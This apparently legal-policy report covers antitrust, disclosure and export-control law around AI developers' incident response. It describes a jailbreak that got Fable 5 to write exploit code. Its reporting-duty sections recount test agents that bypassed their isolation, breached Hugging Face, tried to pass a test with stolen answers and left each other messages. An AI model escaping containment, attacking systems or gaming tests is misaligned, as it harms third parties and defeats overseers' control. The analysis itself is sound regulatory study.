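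Private plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over an alleged agreement to slow down. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower AI development, and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the companies agreed to slow down together, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to each company slowing down on its own. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement from public statements, but companies still have to pay lawyers to defeat a weak case, and the complaint shows how quickly someone will sue over a joint pause.

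Both views are partly right. The risk seems mostly perceived when companies exchange hashes and network addresses, because the 1925 decision and the 2014 statement both favour them, but it is real when they agree to a joint pause or jointly refuse to serve a customer. The OpenAI executive Sam Altman wrote after Amodei's essay that companies do not need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work. That is sound advice for sharing indicators, but a company that followed it by signing a joint pause would take a much larger risk.

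### Getting legal protection for a joint response

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other against threats, for a cybersecurity purpose. It expressly does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition. So it could protect a message listing suspicious network addresses, but wouldn't protect an agreement to shut out MiniMax or delay a model.

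It is unclear whether the Act covers distillation. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A company that trained a model on answers from a single genuine account would probably fall outside the Act, while one that used thousands of false accounts to evade a block could fall inside. Just Security considers the Act too focused on traditional cybersecurity to cover current AI risks. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in reading the Act to cover safety research shared between developers, but would prefer an explicit exemption.

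The Act is in force only until December 11, 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, while the Senate version has stalled. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. A developer's response plan should therefore specify what staff may still share if the Act lapses, as it did for about six weeks in 2025.

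For conduct the Act doesn't cover, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. A business review letter states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. It doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, though a judge may find it persuasive. Just Security says these procedures often take months, which is far too slow once an attack has begun.

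The two agencies can respond faster in an emergency. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about public health and COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. On April 4, the Justice Department cleared a plan by five medical suppliers to coordinate deliveries of protective equipment, 22 days after President Trump declared a national emergency. Developers could also avoid the delay by asking the agencies in advance about a standing procedure that sets out which indicators developers will share, who may see them and what developers will never discuss.

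A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act gives stronger protection. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) explains that Title VII of the Act lets the government bring competitors together to plan for national defence in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Officials must sponsor the agreement, the Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work, and government representatives must attend the meetings. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence to federal and state antitrust claims. They also have a defence to breach-of-contract claims if emergency action under the agreement was the main cause of the breach, which could help a developer that had to interrupt a customer's service. Congress made this part of the Act permanent, so it remains in force when other parts expire.

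The Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on May 21, 2020, to develop the COVID-19 agreement. The agreement took effect on August 17, just over five months after the emergency declaration, and the agency adopted the first detailed plan under it, for protective equipment, in December. Because such an agreement can take months to set up, one for AI would need to exist before the crisis.

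An AI agreement would also have to concern national defence. The Act defines this to include protecting critical infrastructure, so a plan to keep attackers from using AI models against power grids should qualify. Mehra argues that presidents have stretched the Act too far and criticizes the Biden administration for using it to demand safety information from AI developers. A general agreement to slow AI research would be open to the same objection.

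| Legal route | What it could protect | Effect on private lawsuits | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 information-sharing act | Exchanging technical indicators | Full antitrust exemption for covered sharing | None while the Act is in force |
| Business review letter | The plan the companies describe | None, though a judge may find it persuasive | Often months; faster in 2020 |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing, but no limits on output | Can limit damages to actual losses | Time to write an agreement and notify the agencies |
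| Defense Production Act agreement | Joint action under a government-approved plan, possibly including refusals and pauses | A defence for companies that follow the plan | Just over five months for COVID-19, and nearly nine to the first plan |
| Proposed Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Sharing, assistance and coordinated delays | A defence if the company proves good faith | Unknown, because Congress has not passed it |

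The bill in the last row, which members of both parties introduced on July 23, 2026, would cover six kinds of AI security risk, including distillation by China and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable an AI system. A company would have to show that it acted only to address such a risk, and would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop the conduct. Just Security's authors support the bill and advised its sponsors, so they are not neutral judges of its safeguards. But the notice requirement does answer part of Ferguson's concern, because officials would learn of each delay before it began. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports a separate attempt to pass an exemption through the annual defence legislation.

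None of these routes protects a company from competition authorities in Europe, where developers also sell access to their models.

### What a developer may tell the government

The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may tell the government more than what it may tell another company. Unless an exception applies, a provider covered by the Act may not voluntarily give an American government agency a customer's prompts or records such as payment details. The Act would let OpenAI send Anthropic the payment details behind a suspicious account, but OpenAI would need an exception to send them to the FBI. OpenAI's own privacy promises might still forbid both disclosures.

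It is uncertain whether the Act protects prompts sent to an AI model. It covers services that store or process data for the public, which seems to describe a chatbot. But its protection for data sent for processing applies only if the provider isn't allowed to use the contents for other purposes, and many developers reserve the right to train on customers' conversations. A developer might also argue that it is the intended recipient of a prompt and can consent to disclosing it. Courts haven't settled these questions, so a cautious lawyer would assume the Act applies.

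Some exceptions apply without an emergency. The provider can disclose contents if the customer consents, perhaps through clear wording in the terms of service. It can disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property, which would probably let Anthropic give investigators a sample of the distillers' prompts, though not necessarily all 16 million exchanges. It can also give police contents it came across inadvertently that appear to concern a crime. That exception is a better fit for an engineer who happens to see a threat while repairing a server than for a monitoring system built to look for threats.

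For cyberattacks, the 2015 information-sharing act also lets companies share threat indicators with the federal government, even where other laws would prohibit it, as long as they first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. If Congress lets the act lapse in December, developers will lose both this permission and the antitrust exemption.

Unless an exception applies, investigators need at least a subpoena to get a customer's name and payment details, and should expect to need a warrant for the prompts. To get a warrant, an agent must give a judge specific facts, but the developer may be unable to disclose those facts without the warrant. The developer can save the evidence and describe the method of attack in general terms, but a judge may find that description too vague.

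### When a suspected attack counts as an emergency

The emergency exception from the payroll exercise can break this circle, because the provider needs only a good-faith belief that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider doesn't have to disclose anything, even if the FBI asks.

The exception doesn't require an attack to have started. Congress removed the word "immediate" from the description of the danger in 2002. But disclosure still has to be urgent, and the danger has to be physical. The table applies the test to some invented cases:

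| What the developer sees | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| Thousands of accounts collecting answers to train a rival model | No, because nobody is in physical danger |
| A customer writing code to steal bank records | Probably not, because the expected harm is financial |
| A customer testing code against a named hospital's intensive-care systems | Probably, because patients could die if it works |
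| A student asking how a dangerous virus spreads | No, without some sign of intent |
| A customer who has bought laboratory equipment, asks how to grow the virus and names a target | Yes, even if the attack is weeks away |

A biological attack in preparation can be urgent long before anyone releases a pathogen, because police need time to find the suspect and secure the material. A cyberattack is harder to judge because the danger depends on what the target computer controls. The same code might take down a school's website for a day or stop the ventilators in a hospital. The developer's duty lawyer therefore needs to know the likely target as well as what the code does.

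An automated alert alone is weak evidence. Suppose a monitor scans 100 million conversations a week and wrongly flags one in 100,000. It will produce 1,000 false alarms a week, so even if it also catches ten real plots, about 99 percent of its alerts will be wrong. A person should read the conversation before the company sends it to the FBI, and should write down why the danger seemed real. If the customer was only writing a novel and sued, that note would help show that the company acted in good faith.

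The developer should send only what relates to the emergency, which may be one conversation from an account with three years of history. If an FBI agent then asks it to search other customers' prompts, a court could treat the developer as acting for the government, and the search might need a warrant.

The emergency exception allows disclosure only to government agencies, so the developer can't use it to send the conversation to a rival that the customer might try next. The developer can send the rival the account records if its privacy promises allow it, and ask the FBI to pass on a warning about the conversation.

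## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

A government can order a developer to cut off its customers, and the developer may have no time to prepare. On Friday, June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products built on the same underlying model and released three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either product without a license, including those on its own staff in the United States.

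Anthropic turned both models off for all customers worldwide that evening. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company did this because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

### Eighteen days under export controls

The Commerce Department did not announce the letter, but reporters obtained copies and its wording became public. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, Lutnick required a license "until further notice" for any transfer of the models to any country or any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic gave the time the letter arrived and said it contained no specific details of the security concern.

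*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply but gives no source. Anthropic's two statements don't mention a 90-minute deadline.

The trigger for the order is better documented. Anthropic says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, declined to confirm or deny this but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026).

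Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Fable 5 customers got access back on July 1.

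According to Spencer Fane, the June 30 letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for deciding whether either had happened and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

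Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also mistakenly blocks ordinary programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

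### How using a model became an "export"

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Commerce can send one without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used such letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The letters often come before a broader public rule.

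If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the rules treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a deemed export. Without this rule, a company could avoid the controls by inviting foreign engineers to read its blueprints in the United States. Lawful permanent residents do not count as "foreign persons", so a French researcher with a green card could keep her access while a colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

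The letter cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said Commerce had never used that power. The second, a regulation numbered section 744.22(b), covers exports at risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

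Both grounds depend on whether giving someone access to a model is an export. A foreign employee who can copy the weights plainly receives the technology, but a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as releasing the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Commerce advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have the power to control it.

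The government could answer that access to a model amounts to release, because a customer can distill the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review replies that, in a similar case, export rules don't treat giving a foreign national a compiled program in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

The other answer concerns what the model writes. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might cover instructions for a cyberattack. On that theory, Commerce could restrict those instructions but would have more trouble justifying a ban on a Canadian accountant asking Fable 5 about a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably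 separate the two kinds of request.

The worldwide scope is the weakest part of the order. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using a rule about certain countries to restrict foreigners everywhere. In Harvard Law Review's view, the emergency economic powers that officials might use against someone who stole model weights would have been an even weaker legal basis for the order.

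### Penalties, appeals and a customer's lawsuit

A company that considers such a letter unlawful still has strong reasons to obey it first. Under the 2018 Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A civil penalty doesn't require intent and can reach the greater of $300,000 (more after adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running behind a nationality filter that mistakenly let in 1,000 foreign users, and each counted as one violation, the maximum civil penalty would have exceeded $300 million.

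The company has no right to a hearing before the letter takes effect. Export rules let a company appeal an adverse decision to the under secretary within 45 days, but the restriction normally continues during the appeal. Anthropic would have been asking Kessler, the under secretary, to overrule his superior. It could also have applied for a license, which the agencies have up to 90 days to decide. A court challenge is difficult because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually rely on to challenge a federal agency. A company can still argue that the official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

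Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and its technical staff met officials almost every day. The Next Web (2026) reports that one of its customers, the American legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order canceled. Legion had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. No court appears to have ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so Commerce could argue that it is again.

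It is also unclear whether Commerce followed the procedure its statute requires. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before officials identify an emerging technology (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Kessler said in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. But he was comparing "is informed" letters with license applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review, and that comparison doesn't answer the question about section 4817.

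### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Rozenshtein summarizes a fuller version of the government's case given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused.

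Anthropic answered that the finding was minor. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, also found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, Chinese military intelligence could already get everything in the demonstration from a Chinese model.

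But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what the Amazon researchers had produced. The same technique might have unlocked something worse. Anthropic says it didn't, because Fable 5's safeguards block many harmless requests to leave a safety margin, and the technique unlocked only requests within that margin. Anthropic also says that CAISI, NIST's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find this about the old safeguards, the emergency order is hard to defend. However, only Anthropic's account of the finding appears to be public, and Commerce has not published its own assessment. Kessler said only that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks.

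More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 supporting Anthropic and asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Freifeld, who covered the letter for Reuters, also quotes a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, though no official has confirmed the approval.

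Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge reviewing that separate decision called the government's record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This evidence is circumstantial, and the administration also put pressure on a rival, OpenAI, which first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at the administration's request. Anthropic, however, received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request.

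The two sides disagreed more about how the government should stop a release than about whether it should have the power to do so. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to keep a dangerous model off the market, but wanted Congress to legislate a procedure that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to a narrow jailbreak being grounds for withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model.

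After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would help officials explain why one jailbreak justifies an order and another doesn't, though developers have an interest in setting the threshold high.

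On August 3, five Democratic senators sent the administration a letter with nine questions, asking it to explain its policy (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked what standards and legal powers officials would use to restrict a model, who would decide, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and whether sudden shutdowns would push customers towards Chinese models. The senators requested an answer within 30 days, but no reply appears to be public. One of them, Chris Coons, is due to become chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in January, according to The Straits Times' *Trump's commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. As chair, he could call officials to a hearing on the subject.

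### Could Anthropic have kept some customers online?

A complete shutdown was probably the only safe choice for the public version of Fable 5 that night. Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses, but an address gives only a rough location. Foreign students, temporary workers and tourists in the United States would still have had access, while American citizens travelling abroad would have lost it. Asking each user to tick a box confirming US citizenship or permanent residence would have been quick but weak, since Anthropic could be penalised even for letting someone through unintentionally.

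Mythos 5 was easier to manage because Anthropic had chosen each organization that used it. Some of those organizations may already have checked their employees' citizenship or residency status, as American defence contractors do for controlled military technology. Suppose one had 200 approved users and could show that 180 were citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic could have disabled all 200 accounts on Friday and restored those 180 on Monday without a license, while the other 20 would have had to wait.

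Even this would have required preparation by both companies. The June 26 letter was simpler because it approved whole organizations and let them keep their foreign employees. Commerce accepted this much narrower restriction after two weeks of talks. Anthropic might have reached the same result sooner if it had been able to propose a list of organizations on the first evening.

The order could also have slowed the repair of the safeguards. Rozenshtein notes that a control on foreign employees might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government. Commerce didn't exempt Anthropic's foreign staff until June 26, and then only for Mythos 5. A developer's first license request should therefore cover the people who maintain the safeguards.

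The table lists what a developer would need to have ready before a similar letter arrives:

| Preparation | What to have ready | Use on the first evening |
|---|---|---|
| User checks | Business customers' confirmation of which users are citizens or permanent residents, plus a country filter | Identifies accounts the developer can restore without a license |
| Staff access list | Each employee's export status and access to the weights and to the running model | Lets permitted engineers keep working |
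| Partial shutdown | Tested switches for each model, customer group and cloud platform | Stops everyone first, then restores permitted groups |
| Substitute model | An older model that customers have already tested and accepted | Keeps customers' products running |
| Customer notices | Approved messages naming the affected models and the substitute | Go out within minutes |
| Export lawyer on call | A draft license application, an account on Commerce's online portal and officials' phone numbers | Asks Commerce that night what it will accept |

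The partial shutdown is difficult because users may reach a model without knowing it. A coding tool might call Fable 5 in the background, or switch automatically to the newest Claude model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to map these connections, including rules that send requests to another model when the first is unavailable. Fable 5 was also sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the developer needs a contact at each company who can turn the model off.

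Most people wouldn't want to prove their status by showing a passport to use a chatbot, and a developer that collected millions of passport scans would have to protect them from thieves. It makes more sense to ask only business customers to verify status, since they can check their own employees. When the developer checks its own staff, it has to avoid unlawful discrimination. The Justice Department advises employers to keep export-control checks separate from the paperwork that proves an employee may work in the United States.

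Customer contracts should specify what happens if a government order makes a model unavailable. Spencer Fane notes that an 18-day suspension falls between a short outage, which usually earns the customer a credit, and a permanent loss of service, which might let the customer cancel. A clause could require the developer to notify customers immediately, stop charging fees after a day, help them move to another model, and let them cancel after, say, 14 days. Customers would then know their rights while the developer's lawyers dealt with the government.

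A developer may also get a warning before the formal letter. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had already refused a request to fix or withdraw the model. Axios also reports that the administration complained the company hadn't responded seriously. The House members asked Lutnick when officials had first raised the problem and whether they had asked for a voluntary fix, but the dates don't appear to be public. In any case, a response plan should bring in the incident commander and the export lawyer when a senior official calls about a released model. They could offer a temporary measure, such as turning off the model's security functions for the weekend, while engineers examine the evidence.

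### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which appeared to take a different approach by setting up voluntary cooperation between frontier developers and the government. A developer could give officials access to a new model up to 30 days before its release and work with them to choose trusted partners for early use. National security officials had 60 days to create a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

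Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) quotes the executive order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lutnick then imposed a license requirement on two models that were already on the market. The disclaimer probably gave Anthropic little legal protection, because Commerce relied on the 2018 Act and an executive order can't repeal an act of Congress.

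Kessler has since linked the voluntary process to the export power. He told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. A developer can still legally decline to submit a model for review, but since June it has had to consider the risk of receiving an "is informed" letter the week after launch.

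The 60-day deadline passed on August 1. Fortune (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent edits to a draft framework in late July and reportedly attended a closed-door meeting about it on August 4. At the end of August, Spencer Fane wrote that the government still hadn't publicly confirmed a framework. Taking part in one wouldn't be guaranteed to protect a developer from a similar order. If the person close to Anthropic is right, the company had let the government test Fable 5 and received its approval three days before the letter.

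### How the European Commission could recall a model

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, seven weeks after Lutnick's letter, so the Commission couldn't have used them against Fable 5 in June.

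A case might begin when the Act's scientific panel of independent experts warns the Commission that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer. If these aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. It can ask for the source code or for access through the developer's interface, and can hire outside experts to do the testing.

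Before requesting a restriction, the Commission may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. The June 30 settlement with Anthropic worked similarly, except that Lutnick kept the power to reopen it without stating any criteria. The Commission can demand safety measures for a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

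The developer also has procedural rights that Anthropic lacked. The Commission must give its exact reasons, explain how the developer can challenge the decision, and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before it acts. Ten working days from June 12 would have ended on June 26, the day Commerce first relaxed its order. The developer can then ask the EU's courts to annul the decision and, in urgent cases, to suspend it until they rule.

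The Commission can skip the advance hearing if the matter is too urgent, but it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review what it did. A developer facing a claim that its model can attack hospitals might therefore not get ten days. But a European recall would be technically easier to carry out than the American order. The Act covers models on the EU market, so the developer would mainly need to know which country its customers are in, not their citizenship. It can usually tell this from billing records and internet addresses.

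## Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

Officials often depend on developers to tell them about a dangerous model, and three AI laws make some of these reports compulsory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has required reports about the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused to.

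California and New York both require reports of "critical safety incidents" and define the term in the same words. The EU uses the term "serious incident".

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
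| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Injury or death | Any death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model | Same as California | Death or serious harm to someone's health |
| Catastrophe | A model contributes to over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one of three listed ways | Same as California | No separate category |
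| Other harm | Not covered | Not covered | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| Model deceives its developer | Covered if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Same as California | Not listed |
| Weight theft | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Same as California | Not listed in the Act, but the code sets a five-day deadline |
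| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from deciding that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

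In both states, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report. New York also requires these developers to register. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and that companies have until January 1 to register. Each must name three people whom officials can contact, and a company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

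### Stolen weights

The developer would not have to report the hypothetical Friday theft in California or New York, even after the weights appeared on a public network, because the thief has not yet hurt anyone. It would have to report the theft if, for example, a criminal used the stolen model months later to attack a hospital and a patient died.

The 24-hour rule doesn't fill this gap. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights counts as such an incident only after it has caused death or injury. On a literal reading, neither state's law requires a warning when a violent group has just stolen a model that could help it attack hospitals. The developer may still call the police in that situation and should do so.

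The catastrophe category also doesn't apply when a person copies the weights, even if they are worth more than $1 billion. It requires the model itself to assist with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, the developer would find it much harder to argue that the category didn't apply.

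SB 53's whistleblower section defines incidents more broadly, including weight theft that results in damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, since it covers staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, but it doesn't require the company to report anything. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the company also has no duty to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger to the public. An employee who learned of one could lawfully tell the state's attorney general even if the company didn't report it.

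The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, had a broader reporting rule that never took effect. It required reports of events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists two such events: unauthorized access to model weights, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request. Hochul had negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the narrower definition on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

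### Did California law require a report of the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test that should have kept them offline. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that California's law arguably didn't require a report, though many people would expect reporting laws to cover such an event.

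Nobody was physically hurt, so the breach can't fall under the categories for injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control, even if OpenAI lost control of its agents. Hugging Face's losses were far below the $1 billion threshold. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has several conditions.

The criterion requires that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But Arnold and Llerena point out that one could also say the agents just used every available means to complete their task, and that public reports didn't establish whether they tried to hide what they did. The messages the agents left each other, which OpenAI disclosed a month later, show that they got around their isolation, but a message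 in an unexpected place isn't necessarily meant to mislead anyone.

The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. This condition is probably met, because OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack targets in a closed environment. It hadn't designed the test to see whether they would attack a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is that the agents' behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena reason that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk somewhat, and that a breach with limited financial damage is far less severe than an event with mass casualties.

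California could argue that SB 53 required OpenAI to report this breach. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. The law also requires only a demonstration of increased risk, so the damage can be small. Agents that find an unknown flaw and break into a technology company might be able to do the same to a power company. OpenAI could answer that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the breach is weak evidence of the risk when those safeguards are on. No court or agency appears to have interpreted the increased-risk requirement, and OpenAI's duty to report may depend on how it is read.

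Officials might have learned very little even from a mandatory report. California requires developers to give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on July 20, when it compared evidence with Hugging Face, the report was due on August 4. By then the company had published more than the report had to include. The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed one, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries starting in January 2027, but without identifying the companies.

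### The same breach in New York and Europe

New York's law wasn't in force in July. If it had been, the case would have depended on the same disputed phrase, and OpenAI would have had less time to interpret it. The company would have had to report by July 23 if what it learned on July 20 supported a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred. The duty to report wouldn't have required proof that the agents meant to deceive anyone. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* therefore advises companies to assess the facts against the definition while they investigate, instead of assuming that a report can wait for final confirmation.

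OpenAI might also have argued that the New York law did not cover one of the two models. That law explicitly covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's has no such limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). One model was unreleased, and the New York law would not have covered it if OpenAI had built and run it entirely elsewhere. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, would be covered if OpenAI offered it to New Yorkers.

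The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose *models* to report serious incidents, but it defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*. The Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface. OpenAI's agents combined a model with software that let it run commands, so they probably count as a system. Stolen model weights are harder to fit into the definition, because they aren't a system and haven't malfunctioned.

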